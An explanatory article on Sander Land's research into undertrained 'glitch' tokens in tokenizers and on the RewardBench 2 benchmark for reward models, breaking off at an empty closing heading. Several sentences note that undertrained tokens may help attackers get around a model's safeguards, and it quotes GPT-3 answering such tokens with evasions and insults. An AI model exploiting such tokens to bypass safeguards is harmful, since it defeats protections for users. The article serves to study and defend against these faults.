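# Sander Land's research on undertrained tokens and reward model evaluation

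## Sander Land's work, and what tokenizers and reward models do

Sander Land is a machine learning researcher who studies tokenizers and reward models. A tokenizer turns text into the numbers a large language model processes, and a reward model scores the language model's answers during training. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed automatic ways to find tokens that a model never properly learned. Land also worked with Malik, Pyatkin and four others on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched that benchmark and several others for questions whose official answer is wrong.

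Land (2024) called the tokenizer an "important but often neglected component" in *Terrible tokenizer troubles in large language models*, a talk at the PyData Amsterdam conference. According to his speaker biography, he was then a machine learning engineer at Cohere, a language model company, and worked on reward modelling, evaluation and post-training (the stage in which developers shape how a model answers, after it has learned to predict text). *Fishing for Magikarp*, *RewardBench 2* and *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025), a tokenizer paper with Catherine Arnett, also list him at Cohere. He had moved to Writer, Inc., another AI company, by December 2025, when Land and Pinter (2025) examined an alternative way of building tokenizers in *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?*. The 2026 audit and *MinGram* (2026), a tokenizer paper he wrote alone, also list him at Writer.

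Land worked on RewardBench 2 while at Cohere. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, led the work, and the six other authors all have an AI2 affiliation. Land's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists Writer, Cohere Labs Community and a group called Tokenizer Eval as his organisations, but not AI2.

### Tokens and byte-pair encoding

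A language model computes with numbers, so a tokenizer first converts text into them. It splits the text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and OpenAI used the same tokenizer for GPT-3. Many of these tokens include the space before a word, which researchers write as an underscore, so `_the` is the word "the" with the space before it.

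Nearly all current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) to build the vocabulary. The algorithm starts with single characters or bytes and a sample of text. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, replaces that pair with a new token throughout the sample, and counts again. For example, "t" and "h" may become "th", and then "th" and "e" may become "the". The algorithm stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. This produces a list of tokens and a list of merges, and the tokenizer applies those merges to new text in the same order.

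BPE keeps every token it makes, including those it needed only as intermediate steps towards longer ones. The username TheNitromeFan occurred so often in the sample for GPT-2's tokenizer that it got its own token, `_TheNitromeFan`. To make that token, the algorithm first had to make `_TheNitrome`. The two are numbers 42,090 and 42,089 in the vocabulary, so the algorithm made one directly after the other. The tokenizer uses the longer token whenever the username appears, which leaves `_TheNitrome` for the few texts, hardly any, that contain that string without "Fan".

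Ordinary words also leave fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains `_practitioner`, `_practitioners` and the leftover `_practition`. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the leftover appears only 13 times in a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, mostly in misspellings. A developer can't simply delete such a fragment, because later merges may depend on it. Land gives this as one reason to prefer tokenizers that store a plain list of tokens with scores.

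### Embeddings

Inside the model, each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2). The model uses embeddings at both its input and its output. At the input, it looks up each token's row in a large table and uses that row in its calculations. At the output, it multiplies its final internal result by the row for each token in the vocabulary, and the tokens with the largest products are the most probable next tokens. Some models, such as GPT-2, use the same table for both, which researchers call tied embeddings. Others, such as the open model GPT-J, have two separate tables.

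At each training step, the algorithm raises the output score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of all the others. A token that never occurs in the training text is always among the others, so its output row shifts until the model almost never produces the token. Training adjusts an input row only when its token occurs in the input, so the absent token's input row stays close to its random starting value, unless the developers use weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights toward zero. With tied embeddings, the token has a single row for both input and output, and the output updates determine its value.

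If a user later types that string, the model receives a list of numbers to which training gave no meaning, and it has also learned never to output that token. Land and Bartolo call these tokens undertrained, and reserve "untrained" for tokens with clear signs that they never occurred in training. They detect undertrained tokens by looking for the traces this process leaves in the two tables.

### The SolidGoldMagikarp token

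Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins (2023) found such tokens by accident at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, while working on a method for generating prompts that force a model to give a chosen output. They sorted GPT-2's embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. They expected typical members of the clusters, but the same few strings kept appearing, including `_SolidGoldMagikarp`, `_TheNitromeFan` and `cloneembedreportprint`. Many of these had embeddings close to the average of all 50,257.

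A web search explained little, so Rumbelow and Watkins turned to ChatGPT. When they told it to repeat `_SolidGoldMagikarp`, it returned "distribute", and for `_TheNitromeFan` it returned "182". A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions gave even odder responses, including evasions ("I can't hear you"), made-up spellings and insults ("You're a jerk"). They then tested the entire vocabulary with similar requests and found 374 problem tokens. They judged 133 of them "truly weird". The other 241 were mostly parts of familiar words, such as `bsite`, which ChatGPT completed to "website".

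The insults made the story famous, but a copying experiment in Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, is better evidence. They showed each model three examples of a string and its exact copy, then gave it a new string to copy. GPT-J correctly copied only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, but all 100 ordinary English words and all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. So the strangeness of the text can't be the problem. The tokenizer splits a nonsense string into short, well-trained tokens, but encodes `_SolidGoldMagikarp` as a single undertrained token. The larger of two GPT-2 models copied 43 of the 85 anomalous tokens. In that model, the anomalous tokens lay unusually far from the average embedding rather than close to it, so distance from the average isn't a dependable way to find them.

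The original post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, also reported that the tokens seemed to make GPT-3 give varying answers at temperature 0, where a model should always give the same one. This observation has held up less well, as a commenter replied that it happened regularly with ordinary prompts too.

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that some strings were in the vocabulary but missing from the training text because OpenAI had built the tokenizer from raw web pages and trained the models on a more carefully selected collection. Readers of the post then traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit section where people count upward together, one number per comment. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan are usernames from its leaderboard. The most active members had posted tens or even hundreds of thousands of comments there. Such names are very frequent in a raw copy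 of Reddit, so BPE makes tokens for them. A filter that removes comments without real text then removes nearly every place where the names occur.

This explanation is reconstructed from usernames and a leaderboard, not from OpenAI's records, and it probably doesn't cover every case. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* questions whether exclusion from the training data explains most of these tokens, and attributes many of them to BPE leftovers like `_practition`. A comparison by Land and Bartolo supports the broader idea that the tokenizer was built from text that differed from the models' training data. GPT-2, GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 all use GPT-2's tokenizer. `_SolidGoldMagikarp` failed Land and Bartolo's test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but was not among the confirmed failures in GPT-2, whose training data was probably closer to the text used to build the tokenizer.

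OpenAI appears to have patched ChatGPT within two weeks of the post, but in June 2023 Willison (2023) reported in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 read that string, the beginning of another counter's username, as "jndl" or "JDL". He also passed on the term "glitch tokens", which became the common name, from the prompt engineer Riley Goodside. Researchers are still working on repairs, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) keeps the model's weights frozen and changes how the tokenizer splits the affected text. According to Land and Bartolo, undertrained tokens take up room in the vocabulary, can break an application that processes outside data, and may help an attacker get around a model's safeguards.

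### Reward models

The reward model is used later, during post-training, when developers train a language model to give better answers. They need a measure of answer quality that a computer can apply many thousands of times. A program can check the answer to a sum, but nobody can write one that judges advice or the clarity of an explanation. People can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, however, and a reward model learns from such comparisons.

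Each training example consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" and one marked "rejected". The verdict may come from a person, from another language model or from a check against a known solution. The reward model is typically a language model too, with a final layer that gives a single number instead of a next word. Malik and colleagues use the standard way to connect these numbers with preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B to the same prompt have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

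$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1 this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), so the first answer has a 73% chance of being preferred. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, since only the gap matters. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. A single score therefore means little without the score of another answer to the same prompt.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is $\log(1 + e^{r_\text{rejected} - r_\text{chosen}})$. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the penalty is 0.31. If someone has marked the pair the wrong way round, the same scores give a penalty of 1.31, and training pushes the reward model toward scoring the worse answer higher.

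Developers use trained reward models mainly for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, though they can also use them to filter training data. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model, but it takes extra computing time to generate the answers that are discarded. The method depends on accurate scores. If the reward model scores confident wrong answers too highly, a larger N mainly gives it more of them to choose from.

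Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, called the policy model in this setting. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy model's weights to make answers that score better than expected more probable and the rest less so. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how much a single update can change the model. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, then repeat the cycle with new answers. With best-of-N sampling, a developer can correct errors in the reward model by replacing it at any time, but after PPO the effects of those errors remain in the policy model's weights.

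Land's papers treat tokenizers and reward models separately, so any connection between them is a reader's inference. Still, both lines of work test a component that language models depend on, and an average score can hide that component's faults. Land and Bartolo found that severely undertrained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. Such tokens are rare in normal text almost by definition, so a benchmark of normal questions will seldom contain one, and the model's score will look fine. An average can also hide a reward model's weakness. Malik and colleagues found that the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B averaged 76.7 out of 100 over six kinds of task but scored only 37.2 on following precise instructions. Land and Bikel also count wrong labels in the benchmark itself among the failures that "aggregate accuracy hides".

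## How to find undertrained tokens and avoid creating them

Rumbelow and Watkins found their glitch tokens by chance, then prompted GPT-3 with its whole vocabulary to look for more. Land and Bartolo wanted a method that works on any model with public weights and needs far fewer prompts. They check the tokenizer by itself, rank the remaining tokens by their embeddings, and prompt the model only with the most suspicious 2%.

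### Checking the tokenizer

Land and Bartolo first test the tokenizer without using the language model. They turn each token into text and run that text back through the tokenizer. If this doesn't return the original token, they class the token as unreachable, meaning that no input text produces it. The usual cause is a mistake in the tokenizer's settings or a clash between the learned vocabulary and tokens that a developer added by hand. An unreachable token wastes a place in the vocabulary.

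This round trip doesn't work for every token. UTF-8, the standard way to store text as bytes, uses one byte for an English letter and up to four for other characters. A tokenizer that works on bytes can have tokens that contain only part of a character. Such a token has no readable text, so nobody can put it into a prompt by itself. Land and Bartolo set these partial sequences aside, along with the unreachable tokens, and list both in their reports on individual models.

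### Ranking tokens by their embeddings

The second step scores every remaining token on how likely it is to be undertrained. The choice of score depends on whether the model has separate tables for its input and output embeddings.

If the tables are separate, the indicator is the norm of the token's input embedding, which is its length: the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If a token never occurs, only weight decay changes its input row. With $\eta$ for the learning rate (the size of a training step) and $\lambda$ for the strength of the decay, the row has this length after $T$ steps:

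$$\|w_T\| = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T \, \|w_0\|$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, a row that only decays shrinks to about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps. The rows of common tokens decay too, but updates from the training text keep lengthening them again. A very short row therefore suggests that the token seldom or never appeared in the training text.

Tied embeddings need a different indicator, because the single shared row also changes when the token is absent. Suppose $h$ is the model's final internal result at some point in the text, $u_i$ is the row for token $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives that token. If another token comes next, a plain training step changes the row by

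$$\Delta u_i = -\eta \, p_i \, h$$

A token that never occurs gets only this push, so its row drifts away from the average $h$. This happens to every absent token, so their rows end up pointing in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo explain the shared direction similarly, saying that the model can keep a constant component in its internal result and that rows pointing against it get a low score whatever the text is.

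To find that direction, they average the rows of a few tokens that they know the model never used, such as placeholder entries. They then measure the cosine distance between this reference $r$ and each token's row $u$:

$$d(u, r) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot r}{\|u\| \, \|r\|}$$

The distance is 0 for two rows that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two, with (1, 0) as the reference. An embedding of (0.9, 0.1) has a length of 0.906, so its distance is 1 − 0.9/0.906, or about 0.006, and the token is suspect. For (0.1, 0.9) the distance is 1 − 0.1/0.906, or about 0.89, which gives no reason for suspicion. Only the direction matters, so (9, 1) is just as suspect as (0.9, 0.1).

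### Confirming the candidates

An odd embedding is only indirect evidence that a token is undertrained, so in the third step Land and Bartolo prompt the model to repeat each of the top 2% of candidates. The prompts are repetitive enough that a model should easily repeat an ordinary token. Land and Bartolo confirm a candidate as undertrained only if the model's probability for it stays below 1%.

To check how many undertrained tokens the ranking misses outside the top 2%, Land and Bartolo ran the repetition test on all 49,575 tokens of OLMo v1.7, a model from AI2 with public training data. The test confirmed 191 as undertrained. When they tested only the top 993, it confirmed 175. (Their main results table gives 178 for this model.) Testing 2% of the tokens therefore found 92% of the confirmed ones. The test confirmed about one in six of the top candidates and one in 3,000 of the rest.

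This is good evidence for the ranking, but it compares one part of the method with another. The repetition test doesn't show whether a model failed because it had never seen a token or for some other reason. Because OLMo's training data is public, Land and Bartolo could also compare the indicators with the number of times each token occurs in it.

The results for other models of the time varied greatly. The table shows those for GPT-NeoX (from the research group EleutherAI), Llama 3 (Meta) and Qwen1.5 (Alibaba). The values in the last column are based on the assumption that the tested tokens are exactly 2% of the vocabulary.

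| Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share of those tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 | 1% | 0.02% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 22% | 0.4% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% | 1.7% |

Of the three models, only Llama 3 is within the usual range of 0.1% to 1%. The Qwen1.5 figure is probably too low, because if 83% of the top candidates fail, more tokens just below the cut-off are likely to fail too.

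The method has some other weak points. With tied embeddings, the user has to choose the reference tokens by hand. This takes little effort, according to the GitHub instructions for Land and Bartolo's code. Reference tokens from a related model usually work. For a new family, the user can start with a guess such as token 0, stop the program when it begins prompting, and pick better tokens from the ranked list. The input norm indicator relies on weight decay or something with a similar effect. Without it, the row of an absent token may keep its initial values, although the direction of the output rows can still reveal the token.

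The 1% threshold is strict, so a token that the model repeats with a probability of 5% passes the test even though it is hardly well trained. Land and Bartolo accept such misses to get fewer false alarms, so their counts are best read as counts of the severe cases. They also studied only BPE tokenizers, although neither indicator depends on how the tokenizer built its vocabulary.

### Where the tokens come from

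GPT-NeoX has few confirmed undertrained tokens because EleutherAI trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset, the Pile. AI2 used almost the same tokenizer for OLMo but trained the model on different data, and OLMo has more than 17 times as many.

Land and Bartolo traced several tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to individual documents in its tokenizer's training data. BPE counts how often a pair occurs, not how many documents it occurs in, so one file that repeats a string thousands of times can give that string its own token. If the model's training data omits the file or the repetition, the model gets almost no training on that token.

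Developers also create undertrained tokens by adding them to the vocabulary manually. Cohere, Land's employer at the time, had added emoji to the vocabulary of its Command R model, and many of them were found to be undertrained. BPE creates tokens only for strings that are frequent in the tokenizer's training data, but manually added tokens don't have to meet that requirement.

Land presented such cases at PyData Amsterdam in September 2024. The talk's outline reserved ten minutes for a "zoo of bugs" from individual models, and the abstract connected them to better data engineering in general. That lesson seems right, because in all three cases BPE worked as intended and the trouble started with a decision about data.

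### GPT-4o's vocabulary and its successors

Land and Bartolo noted that GPT-4o's vocabulary contains Chinese phrases from advertising and spam. OpenAI publishes the tokenizer but not the model's weights, which are needed to compute the indicators, so outsiders have to rely on prompts to find undertrained tokens.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, did this systematically. A panel of experts labelled the vocabulary's Chinese tokens of more than two characters and judged 773 of them to be polluted. Of these, 459 referred to online gambling and 219 to pornography. The researchers then asked several models to repeat the tokens. GPT-4o repeated 54% of the polluted tokens and 96% of the normal ones, and GPT-4.1 repeated 52% and 97%.

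GPT-4 Turbo repeated every polluted string. It uses OpenAI's older vocabulary, which has no single tokens for these phrases, so it receives them as shorter, well-trained tokens. This is the best evidence that the tokens, not the subject matter, cause the failures. GPT-4 Turbo also explained the strings correctly 72% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-4o.

It is less clear why GPT-4o never learned tokens whose text is so common on the web. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strings occur in the raw text of early training but not in the later stages. They support this with a Chinese news page from a public web dataset, where one gambling phrase appears 67 times, mostly at the top and bottom. One page isn't enough to confirm the explanation, which remains a guess without access to OpenAI's data.

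OpenAI seems to have kept this vocabulary ever since. Zhang and colleagues noted in August 2025 that GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss models had the same polluted tokens. The docs.rs page for *tiktoken-rs*, an independent library that counts tokens for OpenAI's models, also lists the GPT-5 series and GPT-4o under one encoding. For GPT-6 the evidence is indirect. Willison reported in 2026 that OpenAI hadn't confirmed which tokenizer GPT-6 uses. He also reported that the programmer William Liu had compared seven models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6, on 31 test texts. For each text, all seven models gave the same token count, and the total was 44,794 tokens.

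Newer models with the same vocabulary may not fail in the same way. OpenAI may have trained them on more text containing these strings, and Zhang and colleagues tested no models from after early 2025. Still, the tokens remain in use several generations after the model they were introduced with. A vocabulary is hard to change once other models and software depend on it, which is a good reason to catch such tokens early.

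### Catching them before training

Land and Bartolo recommend that developers process text the same way for the tokenizer, the model's training and its use. Small differences in how they treat tabs or line endings can leave a token unused. The tokenizer's training data should also resemble the model's. After adding tokens by hand, developers should run the round-trip test on the whole vocabulary, which takes very little time.

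The most useful recommendation is probably to look for undertrained tokens after a small test run, before the expensive training starts, while a developer can still change the tokenizer or the data. This check also matters for safety, because text that a model can't interpret may weaken its safeguards.

These checks find bad tokens after the tokenizer has made them. In his later papers, Land changes how the tokenizer works, partly to avoid creating such tokens.

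### SCRIPT

Land and Arnett address tokens that split characters. A byte-level BPE tokenizer merges bytes without regard to character boundaries, so it can join a complete character to the first byte of the next one. GPT-4o's tokenizer has 874 tokens that mix whole and partial characters. One consists of a leftover byte from some character and two line breaks. Such tokens have no meaning of their own and can be undertrained.

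One early merge of this kind can lead to thousands more. Many Thai letters start with the same two bytes, so in one experiment BPE soon merged common characters with the first bytes of the next letter. The following token then started with the rest of that letter, and the problem continued through the text. In the final vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, 42,831 contained both whole and partial characters.

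SCRIPT represents each character by two starting tokens rather than by bytes. The block token identifies the character's block, and the index token gives its place in that block. The characters in a block share a writing system and a broad type, such as Latin letters or Arabic numerals, and SCRIPT splits the largest blocks into smaller ones. Its 468 block tokens and 1,448 index tokens cover every character in Unicode (the international standard list of about 150,000 characters). Before any merging, every character takes two tokens, while byte encoding uses an average of 1.01 tokens per character for English and 2.74 for Japanese.

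Land and Arnett also replace the rules for pretokenization, the step that cuts text into chunks before BPE merges tokens within them. Most tokenizers do this with a long hand-written search pattern. In these patterns, a rule for English contractions such as "I'd" also splits the Hausa word *'dan* ("son"). Land and Arnett cite Land's 2024 blog post about how GPT-4's tokenizer splits punctuation as an example of the odd results these patterns can give. SCRIPT instead starts a new chunk when the writing system or the type of character changes, with exceptions for single spaces and for marks that attach to other characters.

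A separate rule lets BPE merge pieces of one character, or whole characters with each other, but not a whole character with a fragment. The rule also works for ordinary byte-level tokenizers. Across 12 languages, it cut the average number of mixed tokens from 5,193 to 183 in a byte-level tokenizer with GPT-4o's splitting pattern, and from 6,048 to zero with SCRIPT. It also made the encoded text slightly shorter in nearly every case, so there is little reason not to use it.

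The case for SCRIPT's splitting rules is weaker. On multilingual test text, they produced about 2% more tokens than a byte-based tokenizer with GPT-4o's splitting pattern, and about 6% more for Thai. On Hindi, GPT-4's older pattern needed over 50% more tokens than SCRIPT's rules because it cuts words at their vowel signs. Land and Arnett hadn't yet trained a language model with SCRIPT, and they counted mixed tokens, not undertrained ones. Their results show that the rule removes one source of undertrained tokens, but not how much a model gains from it.

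### Unigram and MinGram

SCRIPT keeps BPE's list of merges, and with it the leftovers. Land and Pinter studied Unigram, an older alternative that works in the opposite direction. It starts with far too many candidate tokens and removes them until the vocabulary has the right size. Each token has a probability, and the tokenizer chooses the split of a text with the highest product:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(x_i)$$

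This makes leftover tokens easy to remove. Suppose `_practitioner` has a probability of 0.0001, `_practition` 0.000001 and `er` 0.01. The whole word then has a probability of 0.0001, compared with 0.00000001 for the split into `_practition` and `er`. The tokenizer will hardly ever use `_practition`, so removing it has almost no effect, and no other token depends on it.

Few developers use Unigram, partly because the only authoritative version of its training algorithm is a complicated program called SentencePiece. Land and Pinter explained how the algorithm works and tested which parts matter. They found that some of the computationally intensive parts don't. Repeating the step that estimates token probabilities anywhere from one to five times made no consistent difference. They also replaced the elaborate procedure for removing tokens with a simpler one, Flat Score Pruning, which drops those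 with the lowest probabilities.

With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, standard Unigram encoded Land and Pinter's texts in six languages as 54.0 million tokens, BPE as 53.8 million and Flat Score Pruning as 53.7 million. These differences are tiny, but the tokenizers differed much more in how many of the boundaries between meaningful parts of English words they respected. Standard Unigram scored 0.611, Flat Score Pruning 0.514 and BPE only 0.186. Land and Pinter trained no language models for this study and didn't count undertrained tokens, so the study makes Unigram easier to adopt but doesn't show that it solves the problem.

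Land's solo paper on MinGram comes closer to testing that. MinGram runs BPE to build a vocabulary 15% larger than the target size. It then splits the training text into as few tokens as possible, using Unigram probabilities only to choose between equally short splits, and re-estimates those probabilities from the result. After two rounds of splitting and re-estimating, it deletes the tokens with the lowest probabilities. Developers who already have a BPE program need to add very little to it.

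Land then trained small English language models with nine tokenizers, using 20 random starts for each. He built the tokenizers from one web dataset and trained the models on another, the kind of mismatch that produced OLMo's undertrained tokens. He counted the vocabulary entries that occurred less than once per ten million tokens. BPE had 172, standard Unigram had 24 and MinGram had 9. The models with MinGram also predicted text 0.2% better than those with BPE.

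The count of rare tokens is an indirect measure of undertrained tokens. The training text had 5.86 billion tokens, so a "rare" token could still have occurred more than 500 times, and Land didn't run the embedding or repetition tests on these models. He also used only one model size and one vocabulary size. The details of the removal step clearly matter, though. A variant of MinGram designed to produce the shortest possible encoding had 57 rare tokens. One was `ArticlePubMedGoogle`, apparently a run of link labels from the reference lists of online journals. Standard MinGram splits this string into smaller pieces.

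## How RewardBench 2 measures a reward model, and what its scores predict

Testing a reward model properly takes much more compute than testing a tokenizer, because it requires training a policy model with the reward model and checking whether the policy model improves. In the RewardBench 2 project, each training run took two days on 16 GPUs, while the benchmark takes about eight minutes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The benchmark is a useful shortcut only if its scores predict the outcome of training, so Malik and colleagues also tested whether they do.

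### The trouble with earlier tests

The original benchmark, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), has 2,985 prompts about chat, reasoning and safety. Each prompt comes with one chosen and one rejected answer, and a reward model is correct if it scores the chosen answer higher. Random guessing scores 50% on average, which leaves only the top half of the scale for telling models apart.

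The best models soon had similar scores near the top of the scale. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares eleven models, eight of which scored between 90 and 94. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a policy model with a reward model.) When scores are this close, a few ambiguous items can change the ranking.

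Many of the prompts also came from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which developers use to evaluate finished chat models. If developers have tuned their models on those prompts, the reward model's score and the chat model's score can rise together without either model getting better at new questions. AI2 has since frozen the old leaderboard and warned that many of the top models had trained on contaminated data.

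In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

### Prompts and answers

About 70% of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions from chatbot users who agreed to share them through the WildChat project. Malik and colleagues started with about 3,000 prompts and removed the weaker ones, partly by hand. They also compared the prompts with twenty common evaluations to make sure none overlapped.

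In five of the six domains, each item has one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Most answers come from a pool of 20 language models. Using answers from a single model would give an advantage to reward models built from it, because reward models slightly favour text from the language model they started from. Malik and colleagues found this preference in a separate test with 977 prompts.

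The factuality domain (475 items) tests whether a reward model can detect false statements. The team collected ordinary answers, along with answers from models told to make subtle errors. GPT-4o labelled the answers as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each set of four. The two disagreed on about 30% of the items, which the team discarded. People only spot-checked the rest, so mistakes that both models made may remain in the dataset.

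For the 160 items on precise instruction following, the team added a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" to each prompt. A program checked which answers obeyed it, and the team confirmed by hand that the answer marked correct wasn't worse in some other way. The 183 math items range from school geometry to college calculus. The team found prompts with one right and three wrong answers by majority voting, which treats the most common final answer as correct. They then checked every item by hand, because programs that extract final answers are unreliable.

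The 450 safety prompts come from CoCoNot, an existing collection of requests that a model should decline. GPT-4o judged the answers against written rubrics, and people checked every item. The team left out some types of request where the right behaviour is still disputed. Because each item has one answer that declines and three that comply, the domain can't detect excessive caution, and a reward model that always preferred refusals would score very well.

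Focus (495 items) tests whether an answer addresses the question. A language model slightly rewrote each prompt, and the answers to the altered version became the wrong answers to the original. These can be well written without addressing the original question. The team checked by hand that this method works but did not check every item, so some could have the kind of wrong labels that Land and Bikel later searched for.

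### Scoring questions with several right answers

The Ties domain has 102 items, which Malik and colleagues wrote with help from AI models and checked by hand. One asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers and countless wrong ones. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green. If $r$ is the score, the two tests are

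$$\min r_\text{correct} > \max r_\text{wrong}$$

$$\min r_\text{correct} - \max r_\text{wrong} > \max r_\text{correct} - \min r_\text{correct}$$

Suppose the correct answers score 5.0, 4.6 and 4.5, and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 3.0. The reward model passes on accuracy because every correct answer outscores the wrong one. It also passes on margin because the gap between the lowest correct score and the wrong one is 1.5, which is larger than the 0.5 spread among the correct scores. If the correct answers scored 5.0, 4.0 and 3.5 instead, the reward model would still pass on accuracy but fail on margin, because the gap would be 0.5 and the spread 1.5. A policy model trained on this second set of scores would gain more reward by replacing the 3.5 answer with the 5.0 answer than by replacing the wrong answer with the 3.5 answer.

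The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two tests. The paper describes it in words but doesn't give the weights. The other domains use accuracy. The total is the simple average of the six domain scores, so one item in precise instruction following moves it by about 0.10 points and one in Focus by 0.03. Scores in the smaller domains are also noisier. With 160 items, a score of 40% has a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way.

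### The leaderboard

The table shows some of the scores that Malik and colleagues report. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and LMUnit are language models used as judges, and the others are ordinary reward models.

| Model | Average | Focus | Safety | Ties | Factuality | Math | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
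| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 90.3 | 96.4 | 86.2 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 96.2 | 93.3 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 62.8 | 42.5 |

RewardBench 2 is harder than the original RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.1 on the original and 73.1 on RewardBench 2. INF-ORM, which had the highest original score among the models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), fell from 95.0 to 76.5.

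Precise instruction following is still the weakest domain, but only three of the 21 top models in the paper's results score below 40% on it. The introduction overstates the weakness by saying that leading models score below 40%.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B still ranked first when Fein, Lamparth and colleagues studied biases in reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026). They reported a gap of about 5 points between first and fifth place. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) also lists the Skywork model at 84.1, with Auto-Rubric, a system that judges answers by written criteria, at 82.3. The general-purpose models in the table date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

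Averages from different papers may not be comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain, and *VERA* (2026) has judges select an answer in that domain, which ignores the margins. Domain scores are often more informative than averages. In *VERA*, adapting an 8-billion-parameter judge with the paper's method raised its scores in the other five domains but lowered its safety score from 81.4% to 50.4%.

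Malik and colleagues also trained about 120 reward models to find out what raises the score. They used two collections of comparisons, AI2's Tulu data and a smaller set from the company Skywork. When they started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, training on the Tulu data gave scores of 75.4 on factuality and 76.2 on Focus, while training on the Skywork data gave 62.5 and 92.3. Training on both gave the best average, 72.8. The starting model also affected scores. On math, a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct scored 71.6, while one built on a Llama model ten times as large scored 69.9. Developers usually train on the comparisons only once to avoid overfitting, but eight of the 18 best models in these experiments had gone through them twice.

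### Predicting best-of-16 results

The first validation experiment tested best-of-N sampling with N = 16. AI2's Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations covering math, coding, general reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then scored the answers, and the team calculated how well the language model would have done with the top-scoring answer to each prompt.

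The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and on the seven evaluations had a correlation of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), so differences in the benchmark score account for about three quarters of the variation in the results. The factuality domain was the best single predictor of those results, and the math domain was especially good at predicting results in math and coding.

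This is strong evidence that the benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones, but the benchmark is less useful for choosing between two good ones. The 113 models' scores varied widely, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among the reward models that the team also used for PPO, one that scored 60.0 on the benchmark reached 53.6 in best-of-16 sampling, while one that scored 68.5 reached 52.4.

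The team also chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that which one was picked hardly mattered, and results on the different evaluations no longer correlated. The 0.87 may not hold for a strong model on questions it usually answers correctly.

### Predicting PPO results

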